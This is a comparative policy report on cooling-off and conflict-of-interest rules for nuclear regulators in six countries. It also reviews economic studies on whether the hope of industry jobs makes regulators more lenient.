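The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees Britain's nuclear sites. It is a public corporation set up by statute, with its own board, and the industry pays for most of its work. Its status as a public corporation matters because the government's main rules on taking jobs after leaving public service were written for civil servants.

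Those rules are the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, last updated on 13 October 2025. The first concern they list is that officials might be influenced while still in office by the hope of a job with a particular firm or in a particular sector. American law barely addresses this concern. The rules are also meant to stop former officials from exploiting their contacts, and to stop companies from gaining an unfair advantage by hiring someone who has seen their competitors' secrets.

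Civil servants have to consider the government's business appointment rules before accepting any outside job. The rules apply to members of the Senior Civil Service for two years after they leave, and normally to everyone below that level for one year. Under the *Business appointment rules for Crown servants guidance*, the one-year period covers grade 6, a senior management grade, and below. In exceptional cases, a department can extend that period to two years for a particular post.

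The most senior officials need approval for every job. Others need it only if their circumstances match one of seven triggers. Three of these would catch almost any inspector who wanted to join a company she had inspected:

- she was responsible for regulatory decisions affecting the company in her last two years;
- she had any official dealings with it in those two years;
- she dealt with it repeatedly at any point in her career.

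The American bans have no equivalent of the third trigger. Under it, an official who dealt with a company for years would still have to apply even if she spent her last three years on other work.

In Britain, the department can approve the job outright or attach conditions, which may last until two years after the official's last day of paid service. It can impose a waiting period, forbid her to lobby the government, or bar her from involvement in part of the new employer's business. Permanent secretaries, who run departments, must normally wait at least three months before starting a new job, and they and officials one rank below are generally banned from lobbying for two years.

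A department may pay someone who has to wait before starting a new job, if it has consulted the Cabinet Office and can't find them other work in the meantime. This makes it easier to impose a long wait on someone who needs the income, but it also means taxpayers may pay an experienced official not to work.

An earlier version of the *Business appointment rules for Crown servants* sent the most senior cases to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, known as Acoba. Since the 2025 change, they have gone to the Civil Service Commission, which also oversees civil service recruitment. The prime minister still makes the final decision in most of them, and departments still decide the rest. The Commission can add a note that it considers a job unsuitable, but the note is only advice. The rules list no fine or other penalty for a former official who ignores them, so they depend largely on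 publicity and on employers' wish to avoid embarrassment.

None of these rules mentions the ONR. Its governance framework includes a code of conduct that requires non-executive directors, when they leave, to comply with "any ONR rules on the acceptance of future employment or appointments". This wording does not establish that such rules exist, and the code does not cover inspectors. An ONR inspector's freedom to join a licensee therefore depends more on her contract and the ONR's staff policies than on the published national rules.

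The code is clearer about directors still in office, who have to declare their interests publicly and get the chair's agreement before taking another post. But the ONR explains that under the standing orders, a director with a declared interest has to withdraw from a decision only if the other directors conclude that the interest is serious enough. An American commissioner with a financial conflict under section 208 has to withdraw regardless of what her colleagues think.

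The French-owned company EDF runs Britain's operating nuclear power stations and is building Hinkley Point C. In *Conflicts of Interest (EDF/NNB) and whistleblowing policies* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, said that no board member or executive had declared an interest relating to EDF or its two new British plants since January 2023. It therefore held no records of recusals. The board members and executives may have had no such ties, but the reply can't rule out undeclared ones. It also doesn't cover inspectors, who are more likely to have worked at an EDF plant.

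The best-known recent British case involves Sir Alex Chisholm, a civil servant rather than a nuclear regulator, who ran the energy department when it agreed the Hinkley Point C deal with EDF in 2016. He left that department in 2020, became the civil service's chief operating officer, and later agreed to become EDF's UK chair. Acoba noted a "direct overlap" with his old job but considered the risk minimal, according to Civil Service World's *Chisholm to become UK chair of energy giant EDF*. He still needed clearance years after dealing with EDF because the two-year period runs from the day an official leaves the civil service, not the relevant department.

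The rules also apply to moves into the regulator. Bronwyn Hill, who had run the environment department until July 2015, needed clearance to take a part-time seat on the ONR's board, and Acoba found no conflict (Civil Service World, *Former Defra permanent secretary Bronwyn Hill cleared to take up job*, January 2016). A director arriving from a power company would not have needed clearance under these rules, because they cover only people leaving the Crown's service.

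### France

In France, officials can commit a crime by joining a company they have supervised. Article 432-13 of the Penal Code applies to officials who supervised a private company, made contracts with it, or advised on decisions about it as part of their work. For three years after that work ends, they may not take a job with the company, advise it, or invest in it, except for some holdings such as listed shares. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €200,000 or double the proceeds, whichever is greater.

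The French ban on advice covers behind-the-scenes work, which is the largest gap in the American rules. A former French inspector would commit an offence by telling a company she had supervised how to argue its case, even if she never spoke to her old colleagues. The ban also covers companies that share at least 30% of their capital with the one she supervised, so she could not avoid it by joining a sister company.

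But the ban depends on the work an official did. A specialist in hospital X-ray equipment could leave the nuclear regulator and join a reactor operator the next day without breaking this law.

The French state has owned all of EDF since 2023, but the code treats a state-owned company as private if it operates in a competitive market under private law, and EDF appears to meet that test. The position of the Atomic Energy Commission, a public research body with its own reactors, is less clear. The ban might not cover an official who moved there, even if she had inspected its reactors.

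France has a separate review of officials' job moves that considers more than criminal liability. The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) is an independent body that checks senior officials' declarations and job moves. Members of an independent regulator's governing board need its opinion before they take paid private work within three years of leaving. The HATVP also directly reviews moves from certain senior posts. For most other officials, the manager decides, consulting an ethics officer if in doubt and then the HATVP if the doubt remains.

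The HATVP can approve a move, approve it with conditions, or declare it incompatible with the person's former duties. A typical condition forbids contact with the old department for up to three years, so France can use a representation ban where an employment ban would be excessive. The HATVP can also object to a job that the person could take without committing a crime, for instance because it would cast doubt on the regulator's neutrality, but it cannot waive the criminal ban.

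France now has to apply both sets of rules to a new regulator. On 1 January 2025 it merged its Nuclear Safety Authority, which made the decisions, with the institute that supplied most of the technical analysis. The new Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR) is led by a board of five. The criminal ban should cover the analysts as well as the decision-makers, because it extends to advice on decisions about a company. The HATVP procedure is harder to apply, because it was designed mainly for public-law staff and many of the institute's specialists had private-law contracts.

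In France, a 2017 law on independent authorities bars board members from deliberations about any organisation they worked for in the previous three years. This affects the ASNR's first chairman, Pierre-Marie Abadie, who ran Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, for ten years before he became head of the old safety authority in November 2024. Andra wants to build a deep repository for France's most dangerous waste, and needs a licence on which the regulator advises. The law should keep Abadie out of Andra's cases until late 2027, whereas the American rule would have excluded him for only one year. The drawback is that the regulator's chairman can't take part in one of the biggest decisions of his term.

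The most instructive prosecution of a departing official comes from banking. François Pérol was an economic adviser to President Sarkozy when two French banking groups were preparing to merge, and in 2009 he left to run the merged group. Prosecutors charged him under the Penal Code, but a Paris court acquitted him in 2015 and an appeal court upheld the acquittal in 2017. The two sides disputed whether his work at the presidency counted as the formal kind of advice that the law covers. A nuclear inspector's signature on a report would be much easier to prove than an adviser's influence on a president, so the ban is probably easier to enforce against inspectors than against the political figures who get most of the publicity.

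### Canada

Canada's Conflict of Interest Act treats full-time and part-time holders of the same job differently. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission has up to seven permanent members, appointed by the federal cabinet, who together decide on licences for major facilities. Its president works full-time and is a "reporting public office holder" under the Act, while members who sit part-time for a daily fee are ordinary public office holders with fewer obligations.

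In Canada, a former president of the commission may not, for one year after leaving, work for or join the board of any organisation with which she had "direct and significant official dealings" in her last year. She also may not make representations for anyone to public bodies with which she had such dealings. France's ban on taking such jobs lasts three times as long. Earlier dealings don't count under the Canadian rule, but few large operators would go a whole year without appearing before the commission.

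The Act contains no employment ban for part-time members, so they can join a licensee immediately after leaving office, although their votes on a reactor licence count as much as the president's. Like the president, they may never switch sides in a specific case on which they acted for or advised the government, take improper advantage of their former office, or give an employer advice based on information that isn't public.

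The Act does not cover career staff, including inspectors. They come under the commission's own conflict-of-interest rules, which follow the federal public service model. Under that model, a one-year restriction on jobs and contacts applies to designated posts, usually managerial ones, and the head of the organisation can shorten or waive it.

The Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, an officer of Parliament, decides on exceptions for the president. The commissioner can waive or shorten the year after weighing the public interest, including how much the new employer would gain from what the person knows. While in office, a president must also disclose firm job offers to the commissioner within seven days. If Canada's rule had applied to Jeffrey Merrifield at the NRC, his acceptance of Shaw's offer would have been on file before he left.

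The Act's penalties are weak. Fines are capped at 500 Canadian dollars and apply to failures to report, not to taking a forbidden job. But the commissioner can order serving officials not to deal with someone who has broken the post-employment rules, which could hurt a person hired for her access to officials more than a fine would.

The Act does little to restrict people arriving from the industry, as the commission's recent presidents show. Rumina Velshi had worked for Ontario Power Generation, the province's state-owned nuclear operator, where she was a director on the project for new reactors at Darlington. She joined the commission as a part-time member in 2011 and was its president from 2018 to 2023. Her permanent successor, Pierre Tremblay, was also a former executive of the company. Both appointments were lawful. The Act requires officials to recuse themselves when a decision could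 further their own private interests or those of relatives and friends, but this doesn't automatically cover a former employer. By 2018 Velshi had been away from the industry long enough to satisfy even Japan's three-year rule.

### South Korea

South Korea has the broadest employment ban of the four. Under its Public Service Ethics Act, officials may not join certain organisations for three years after leaving if the job is closely related to work their department did in their last five years of service. The ban generally starts at grade 4, roughly the rank of a division head, but covers lower grades in some enforcement agencies. For the most senior officials, the job is compared with the work of the whole institution, so working for a reactor operator would almost certainly count as related for a former head of the nuclear regulator.

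The Act therefore covers people who never handled the company's business themselves, while the French criminal ban does not. It also permanently bars former officials from handling matters they personally dealt with in office. Taking a prohibited job can lead to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (roughly $14,000).

In Korea, a public service ethics committee can grant an exception if it finds that the job isn't closely related to the official's former work, or that there are special reasons to allow it anyway. The government regularly publishes the committee's decisions, so Korea is one of the few countries where an outsider could count how often officials apply and how often they succeed.

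South Korea tightened its rules after a scandal over reactor parts and a ferry disaster. In 2012 and 2013 investigators discovered that suppliers had used forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. In May 2013 the regulator ordered two reactors to shut down over falsified cable tests and kept others offline. Prosecutors charged about 100 people. Koreans began to speak of a "nuclear mafia" of former colleagues and classmates at the state-owned operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), its suppliers and the testing firms. In 2014 the Sewol ferry sank, killing more than 300 people, and attention turned to retired maritime officials who had gone to work for the bodies that checked ships.

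The ferry disaster led most directly to the present ban. A revision of the Public Service Ethics Act, in force since March 2015, lengthened the restriction from two years to three and added large commercial state companies and public bodies with safety-inspection duties to the list of restricted employers. This was a big change for nuclear officials because their most obvious next employer, Korea's only operator of nuclear power plants, is a state company, which a ban on private employers alone would not have covered.

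The forged certificates exposed a different route, from the operator to its suppliers. A KHNP manager who approved a supplier's parts might later work for that supplier, just as an inspector might later work for KHNP. A separate law against corruption in the nuclear industry, also in force since 2015, restricted staff of the state-owned nuclear companies. None of the other systems described here treats an operator's own engineers as part of the revolving door, although they are often the first to check a safety component.

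South Korea is also strict about who may become a nuclear commissioner. The law that set up its Nuclear Safety and Security Commission disqualifies anyone who has worked for a nuclear operator, or taken part in its projects, in the previous three years. In October 2018 the commission's chairman, Kang Jung-min, resigned after less than a year. Lawmakers had questioned his eligibility because a project of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had paid for some of his travel when he was an academic. The institute counts as a regulated body because it runs a research reactor. The rule led to Kang's departure even though the sum was only a few thousand dollars and he was known as a critic of parts of the nuclear industry. In Japan, ties to the equivalent institute do not disqualify someone from becoming a commissioner.

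### Six systems compared

The length of a ban is a poor guide to its strictness. France and South Korea both set three years, but the French criminal ban depends on the work the individual did, while the Korean ban depends on the work of the person's department. An engineer who had spent her career on fuel transport might be free to join a reactor operator in France but need a committee's permission in South Korea. In the table, "arrivals" are people who join the regulator from a company or body it regulates.

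| Country | Who is restricted on leaving | For how long | What the rules bar | Who can allow exceptions | Rule for arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Civil servants; the ONR sets its own rules | Usually one or two years | Job, contact or neither, case by case | Department; prime minister for the most senior | Directors declare interests and colleagues decide on recusal |
| France | Officials who supervised the company or advised on it | Three years | Job, advice and investment | Nobody for the criminal ban; HATVP reviews other risks | Board members recuse themselves for three years |
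| Canada | Commission president; designated staff under separate rules | One year | Job and contact | Ethics commissioner; head of the organisation for staff | Recusal over private interests only |
| South Korea | Officials from about grade 4 | Three years | Job | Public service ethics committee | Commissioners need three years without industry ties |
| United States | All NRC staff, with more limits on senior officials | One year, two years or permanently | Contact | Office of Government Ethics or president, in narrow cases | Recusal for one year |
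| Japan | NRA secretariat staff | No end date for returning to METI; unclear for industry jobs | Job | No general waiver known | Commissioners need three years away from operators |

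## Does the prospect of an industry job make regulators more lenient?

The first concern in Britain's rules on jobs after public office is that the hope of such a job might influence officials before they leave. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens among nuclear regulators, and studies of other officials conflict. Patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, but lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had been tougher than the colleagues who stayed.

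### Four ways a job could affect decisions

Economists often treat regulation as a relationship between three parties, as *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) does in its review of the field. The government wants companies to behave well but can't see everything they do, so it employs a regulator to monitor them. The regulator may then learn something that a company would pay to keep quiet. The company could offer a cash bribe, but a well-paid job a few years later could have the same effect without anyone having to mention it at the time.

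De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that officials can exchange leniency for later jobs through an industry's norms, without an explicit deal. Officials can see whom a company hires. If it regularly hires lenient officials, those still in office learn that leniency can lead to a job. They could not learn this from bribes, which are secret.

*A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) compares the prospect of an industry job to a financial option. If the official moves, her gain is αV − K, where V is the company's value, α is the share of that value in her pay package, and K is what she gives up by leaving government. If that figure is negative, she stays and gains nothing. Suppose the package is worth 0.01% of a $10 billion company, or $1 million, and she gives up $400,000. Her gain is $600,000. A 10% rise in the company's value would increase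 it to $700,000, but if the company collapsed, she would stay in government and her gain would only fall to zero. She therefore benefits from decisions that raise the company's value and from decisions that make it more volatile.

The model is theoretical and uses illustrative numbers, so it doesn't measure how any regulator behaved. In nuclear power, it would best fit a commissioner who hopes for a job that pays in shares. An inspector who joins a plant on an ordinary salary has little to gain from a higher share price.

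Officials might also impress employers by being tough. In *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, Che (1995) showed that a regulator who wants an industry job may regulate more aggressively to show off her skill, and that what she learns while preparing for that job may make her better at her current one. Che also argued that even the chance of a corrupt bargain can make a regulator work harder, because she can't sell her silence about a fault until she has found one. Some of these bargains fall through, so the government hears about some faults that a lazier official would have missed.

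Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, looked at how regulators and utilities deal with each other over many years. When managers and regulators leave office at the same time, a company has very little incentive to invest, because nobody will remain to honour any understanding between them. If their terms are staggered and regulators can later work for the company, each side can respond to what the other did, and the company may perform better as a result. For example, an operator might pay for an expensive safety upgrade if it trusts the regulator not to change the requirements halfway through. However, the company can also use the prospect of a job to reward a regulator for overlooking safety problems.

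The other two explanations are that a company may benefit from a former official's influence over old colleagues, and that officials who came from the industry may share its views. Neither depends on officials wanting an industry job while they are in office. The four explanations predict leniency or strictness from different people at different times.

| Explanation | Whose decisions should differ | When |
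|---|---|---|
| A job in return for leniency | Officials who later leave are lenient towards likely employers | Before they leave, especially when companies are hiring |
| Toughness as a display of skill | Officials who later leave are stricter than those who stay | Before they leave |
| Influence through former colleagues | Officials who stay are lenient towards a company that hired their colleague | After the colleague has left |
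| Shared outlook | Officials from the industry are lenient towards all of it | From their first day, whether or not they go back |

### The nuclear evidence

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to study how often reactors broke the rules. The NRC records a violation only if an inspector notices it, so a plant with a clean record may be following the rules, or inspectors may have missed its violations. Feinstein's statistical models accounted for missed violations and for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. Feinstein found that detection rates varied among inspectors, and also examined whether undetected violations were related to "abnormal occurrences", the more significant safety events.

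This variation shows that a plant's record depends partly on who inspects it, so inspectors have room to be lenient. But Feinstein did not compare inspectors who later joined the industry with those who stayed, so the study does not test whether the prospect of an industry job makes them lenient. One inspector may find fewer problems than another because she has less experience, less time, or responsibility for equipment that rarely fails.

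No published study appears to link the later jobs of NRC inspectors or commissioners to the decisions they made in office. Katic traced commissioners' careers but not their votes. Jeffrey Merrifield voted on matters that affected companies with which he was negotiating for a job, but he might have voted the same way without that prospect.

The best-documented allegation of leniency at the NRC concerns Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and does not involve an industry job. In August 2001 the agency was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel, since a broken nozzle could let cooling water escape. It asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to run the plant until the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, and the commissioners received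 it on 21 November. Eight days later the head of the NRC's reactor office decided that the plant could run until 16 February if the owner took extra precautions.

On 7 March 2002, during the shutdown, the owner found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid. GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue to face the country's nuclear power industry since the Three Mile Island accident.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay "in large part" to spare the owner money. He also found that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough. The head of the reactor office told investigators that he had never intended to issue the shutdown order because he thought it lacked a legal basis, although the agency's lawyers had agreed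 to it.

The five commissioners rejected almost all of this in a point-by-point reply (NRC 2003). They pointed out that the August notice had allowed for delays, that the relevant experts had all agreed a short delay raised no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range those experts had predicted. Nobody at the agency knew about the cavity when the head of the reactor office made the decision. The commissioners did accept that staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the owner's precautions.

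The commissioners' reply is fairly convincing about the cracks, but GAO later found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed, and that even this estimate was higher than the agency generally accepted.

None of the inspector general's five findings mentions a future job. He linked the concern for the owner's finances to one of the NRC's own performance goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on licensees. An official who planned to stay at the agency until retirement would have had the same goal.

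Officials can also be lenient because they want to avoid complaints. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that well-meaning officials may make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden from the public. Leaver tested this on American state utility commissions and the electricity companies they regulated, and found that the data fitted this explanation and contradicted regulatory capture. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, suggest that companies add to the pressure by spending money on politics, partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. A nuclear plant's owner will certainly complain about an early shutdown, but people living nearby may not know they have a reason to complain.

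### Why a later job does not prove a favour

Suppose an inspector records five findings a year at a plant where her predecessor recorded ten, and after three years she takes a job with the plant's owner. She may have been lenient because she hoped for the job. Or she may have been lenient by nature and had no plans to leave until the plant's managers, who liked dealing with her, made her an offer. In that case her leniency led to the job, which is an example of reverse causality.

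An inspector who recorded few faults at a plant and later took a job with its owner may not have been lenient. If the owner had improved the plant shortly before she began inspecting it, she would have had fewer faults to record and more reason to want to work there.

Banning the inspector from taking an industry job would make her stricter only if the prospect of one had influenced her. If she was lenient by nature, she would be just as lenient under a ban, and the NRC would do better to supervise her more closely.

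Researchers can't observe motives directly, so the most convincing studies use cases that officials receive more or less at random, or look at influences on job prospects that the officials could not control.

### Favours to future employers

The strongest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide which inventions deserve a patent. Many of them leave for law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that filed them. An earlier version of the study covered more than 10,000 examiners between 2001 and 2015, about 1,000 of whom left to work on patent applications, according to the business school Chicago Booth.

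In the 2024 revision of the study, examiners who left granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The earlier version reported that examiners approved 63% of all applications, so a typical examiner would approve about 71 to 74 of every 100 applications from a future employer. The result held when Tabakovic and Wollmann accounted for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's usual success rate. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

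Patent examiners do not know which firms will have vacancies when they want to leave, so they may have reason to favour several possible employers, and Tabakovic and Wollmann found that they did. Examiners who left had grant rates 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. The favouritism was stronger in years when private employers were hiring more.

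Tabakovic and Wollmann addressed reverse causality by looking at where patent examiners had gone to university, which predicts where they later work but can't have been affected by the patents they granted. Examiners who later left the patent office granted more patents to firms near their old university, while those who stayed did not.

Examiners may also have favoured firms near their university out of affection for a familiar place. Coluccia (2025) found that inventors in an examiner's home county received about 14% more patents after the examiner was appointed. But affection alone does not explain why only the examiners who later left favoured firms near their university.

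Other inventors also cited patents that examiners had granted to a future employer 21% to 27% less often than usual, which suggests that examiners were letting weaker applications through. If the firms had simply filed better applications, their patents should have been cited at least as often as usual. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal, since examiners may just avoid annoying firms they might want to join.

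Smaller studies of other regulators also suggest this. Katic's findings on genetically modified seeds are more consistent with a favour by the official than with lasting influence, because the companies lost their advantage once the official had joined them. Charles-Cadogan cites Dal Bó's finding that members of the Federal Communications Commission who went on to industry jobs increased their support for the industry by nearly 11% in their last year in office. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) summarise a study of American insurance commissioners, which found that those who later moved to the private sector had been more lenient in overseeing insurers' finances.

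### Evidence that employers hire tough regulators

Ed deHaan and three colleagues studied lawyers who handled the SEC's civil cases. Chicago Booth reports that those who left for private law firms had been more aggressive than their peers and had won tougher settlements, as Che's theory would predict. DeHaan acknowledged that the departing lawyers might have chosen cases that were easy to win, or decided not to pursue certain companies, and no data on case selection were available to check this.

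The SEC study showed that law firms hired lawyers who were aggressive in general, but those lawyers may still have gone easy on the firms' own clients. There is also contrary evidence. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) describes a later study of federal payrolls, which found that SEC lawyers enforced more after a restriction limited their options for outside jobs.

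The main study of bank supervisors is larger but less direct. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used online CVs to trace the careers of more than 35,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. If banks were rewarding leniency, the economists expected fewer supervisors to leave for banks during periods of strict enforcement, but more people moved in both directions at those times (Pathe 2014, *Why regulators should go to work on Wall Street*). They proposed that people join a regulator to learn the rules and then sell that knowledge to banks when strict enforcement makes it valuable, an idea they called "regulatory schooling".

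The study compares the total number of moves with the general level of enforcement, so it can't show whether the individuals who left had been strict. When supervisors crack down, banks need people who understand the rules and may hire both lenient and strict supervisors. Seru cautioned that the study did not rule out favours in return for jobs.

Regulatory schooling could also harm the public because officials who can sell their knowledge of complicated rules have a reason to make the rules complicated. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, found some support for this among roughly 500 people who headed 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Agency heads who had moved between government and the private sector were 45% to 60% more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity.

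However, agencies led by people with business experience took 53% more enforcement actions a year than other agencies, and the total value of those actions was nearly six times as high. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people from industry share its outlook and regulate it gently. But a few very large penalties could account for much of the difference in value, and a president who wants an active agency may choose someone with business experience to run it. Even if the NRC is among the 50 agencies, an average across all of them is weak evidence about the NRC itself.

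Earlier studies of shared outlook also conflict. Emery and Faccio describe a 1979 study which found that the Federal Communications Commission decided in broadcasters' favour more often when its members came from broadcasting. A 1986 study extended that work and found that commissioners' industry backgrounds explained little about their votes.

Research on credit ratings suggests how the evidence of favours and of toughness could both be right. Elisabeth Kempf followed 245 analysts at Moody's, a private company that rates how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Emery and Faccio report her finding that investment banks generally hired the more accurate analysts, but that an analyst who was lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. The SEC and banking studies measured toughness in general, whereas Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated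 different firms. A nuclear inspector could likewise be strict at three plants and lenient at a fourth because she hopes to work for its owner.

### What companies gain after hiring an official

Emery and Faccio looked mainly at what happens after officials move to companies. They examined the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the companies had employed at least one former official from the 187 federal agencies in the study. When a company hired someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its chance of winning a contract in a given year was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the move. Companies that hired people who had left the government earlier gained no such advantage.

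The companies were also 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the official arrived. The official may have done the company a favour, or the company may have won the contract first and then hired someone who knew how to carry it out. The increase was no greater for companies that hired the most powerful officials, who could have done the largest favours. Emery and Faccio conclude that companies mainly want former officials' knowledge, which in their study includes personal connections.

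Either way, the government pays more. After hiring a former official, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the resulting price increases were 24% larger. Most of this happened in simpler contracts, so more difficult work is unlikely to explain it.

*How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) found similar benefits in Japan, using about a decade of records on every former civil servant's first job after leaving the civil service. Companies that hired senior officials from elite economic ministries later received more government loans than comparable companies, and investors reacted well to the appointments. About half of the former officials went to public corporations or non-profit bodies instead. Non-profits with former officials as directors won larger government contracts, and those contracts showed signs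 of irregular accounting that Incerti did not find at similar bodies without such directors.

Incerti's interviewees valued former officials' connections but often thought the officials lacked technical or management skills. Incerti argues that ministries steer money towards these bodies partly so that they can promise their recruits a good job after retirement. This supports the suspicion that Japan's economy ministry had its own interest in amakudari at the power companies. But the evidence concerns loans and contracts rather than safety decisions, and Incerti did not examine whether officials were lenient before they retired.

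### Which findings should apply to nuclear inspection

Moss and Carpenter point out in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture varies between agencies in both degree and kind, so a result from the patent office may not hold at the NRC. But the working conditions are similar in some important ways. Patent examiners and nuclear inspectors both make many small judgements about companies they know by name, and their managers check few of those judgements closely. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisor's approval of a patent as mostly a "rubber stamp".

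Unlike a doubtful patent, which leaves a file that anyone can read, a fault that an inspector ignores may leave no record and can stay hidden for years. GAO's report includes an image of rust and boric acid on the lid at Davis-Besse that the resident inspector saw during a refuelling shutdown in 2000, about two years before the owner found the cavity. Bell (2004) reports in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that the NRC acknowledged an "institutional failure" over that shutdown.

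At the Byron plant in Illinois, a cooling-water pipe rusted so badly that it burst. Scientific American's *Whistleblowers Say Nuclear Regulatory Commission Watchdog Is Losing Its Bite* describes a report in which an investigator blamed lapses by a series of NRC inspectors over six years. The inspector general's office later rewrote the report. Those inspectors probably weren't all hoping for a job with the plant's owner. They may have missed the rust because of poor procedures or because each relied on the previous inspector.

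These delays make it safer for an inspector to do the owner a favour, because she could be working for the owner long before anyone discovers what she let pass. They also make the findings about accurate credit analysts less reassuring. A rating agency soon has to correct a bad rating, but a nuclear inspector can build a reputation for skill on the faults she reports, and a prospective employer may never learn about those she missed.

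The small number of nuclear employers also gives inspectors a reason to be lenient. A patent examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to many others, but an inspector who annoys a company with several plants may lose a large share of her job options. She is also more likely to be inspecting a company she would like to work for. However, a reactor owner has a stronger reason than a patent applicant to hire capable inspectors, because a missed fault can wreck its reactor, whereas an inventor loses nothing when an examiner wrongly grants a patent. That should make nuclear companies more willing to hire people who were hard on them.

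The SEC findings apply best to NRC lawyers who handle formal enforcement cases, where future employers can see a tough settlement. Resident inspectors' work is more like that of bank supervisors, but the main study of bank supervisors did not measure individual decisions. The findings on government contracts and loans apply least, because the NRC's main power over licensees is regulation, not purchasing or lending.

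The most plausible effect in nuclear inspection is therefore modest leniency towards particular companies by inspectors who do their job well at other companies. These studies don't justify assuming that everyone who leaves for industry was a lenient regulator.

An effect as small as the one at the patent office would be too small to detect in a single inspector's record. If inspectors normally record ten findings a year and those hoping for a job record 15% fewer, the difference is one or two findings a year, less than the ordinary variation from year to year. Even if findings occurred independently and every plant were equally well run, a researcher would need about 65 years of inspection work from inspectors who later joined licensees, and another 65 from those who stayed, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That could be 22 inspectors in each group with three years'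 work each, and real differences between plants would raise the number needed.

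## Do cooling-off periods change behaviour, and would longer ones help?

Some officials hold down their own pay to stay below the salary at which a cooling-off period applies. Payroll records show this in a few dozen US federal agencies, though probably not at the NRC. It is much less clear that a ban makes officials stricter with industry, and the main simulation suggests that doubling the American one-year ban would barely change their decisions.

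### Staying just below the pay threshold

The one-year ban on senior officials' contact with their old agency applies only to those whose basic pay reaches a fixed level. An official who may want to lobby her old colleagues therefore has a reason to stay just under that level, by turning down a promotion or accepting a smaller raise. If many officials do this, an agency will have unusually many people just below the level and unusually few just above it.

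Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, looked for this pattern in nearly 22 million federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021, one for each employee in each year. For each agency, they counted staff in $1,000 salary bands and fitted a smooth curve to the bands further from the threshold to estimate how many people would have earned each salary near it without the ban. The curve allows for crowding at the top of federal pay grades, where people wait for promotion.

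Of the 166 agencies with enough data, 33 had a statistically significant cluster just below the threshold. They included the SEC and several other financial regulators. When the economists repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies had a cluster, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 33.

In those 33 agencies, about half of the officials who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold stayed below it. Those who found this only just worthwhile gave up an average of $6,388 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary at their agency. Only 4.3% of the employees Kalmenovitz and colleagues could track in these agencies ever had a salary within $5,000 below the threshold, and payroll data can't show whether the others were considering private-sector jobs. The researchers therefore go too far in concluding that nearly half of all employees in these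 agencies are actively considering such jobs.

The estimates also changed a lot during 2023. The table compares the October version with the drafts that Kalmenovitz and colleagues circulated in March and July.

| Version | Agencies with a cluster | Share of staff near the threshold who respond | Pay they give up | Simulated rise in leniency without the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 13 | 32% | 5% | 3% |
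| July 2023 | 35 | 31% | 15% | 1.3% |
| October 2023 | 33 | 49.8% | 7.4% | 1.7% |

Individual agencies also changed groups, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single agency's place in it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had a cluster in March but not in October, and NASA had one only in July.

### Why the clustering reveals a motive

This pay level seems to have no other purpose, so a shortage of senior posts above it is a less likely reason for officials to bunch below it. The economists searched the US Code for 86.5%, the figure that defines the level, and the only other use they found concerned engine efficiency.

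The SEC provides a better test. Many of its staff were exempt from the one-year ban from 2003 until April 2014. SEC staff did not cluster below the pay threshold during the exemption, but they did afterwards. Since the agency and the pay level were the same in both periods, this is good evidence that the ban caused the clustering.

Over their careers, the officials just below the threshold received nearly 30% more promotions than other staff who had come within $50,000 of it, so they weren't poor performers who had stopped rising. Their promotions and raises slowed as they approached the threshold, but their chance of a bonus, which doesn't count towards the threshold, stayed about the same. They were also more likely to leave the government. Those who left were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists, although fewer than one in 100 did.

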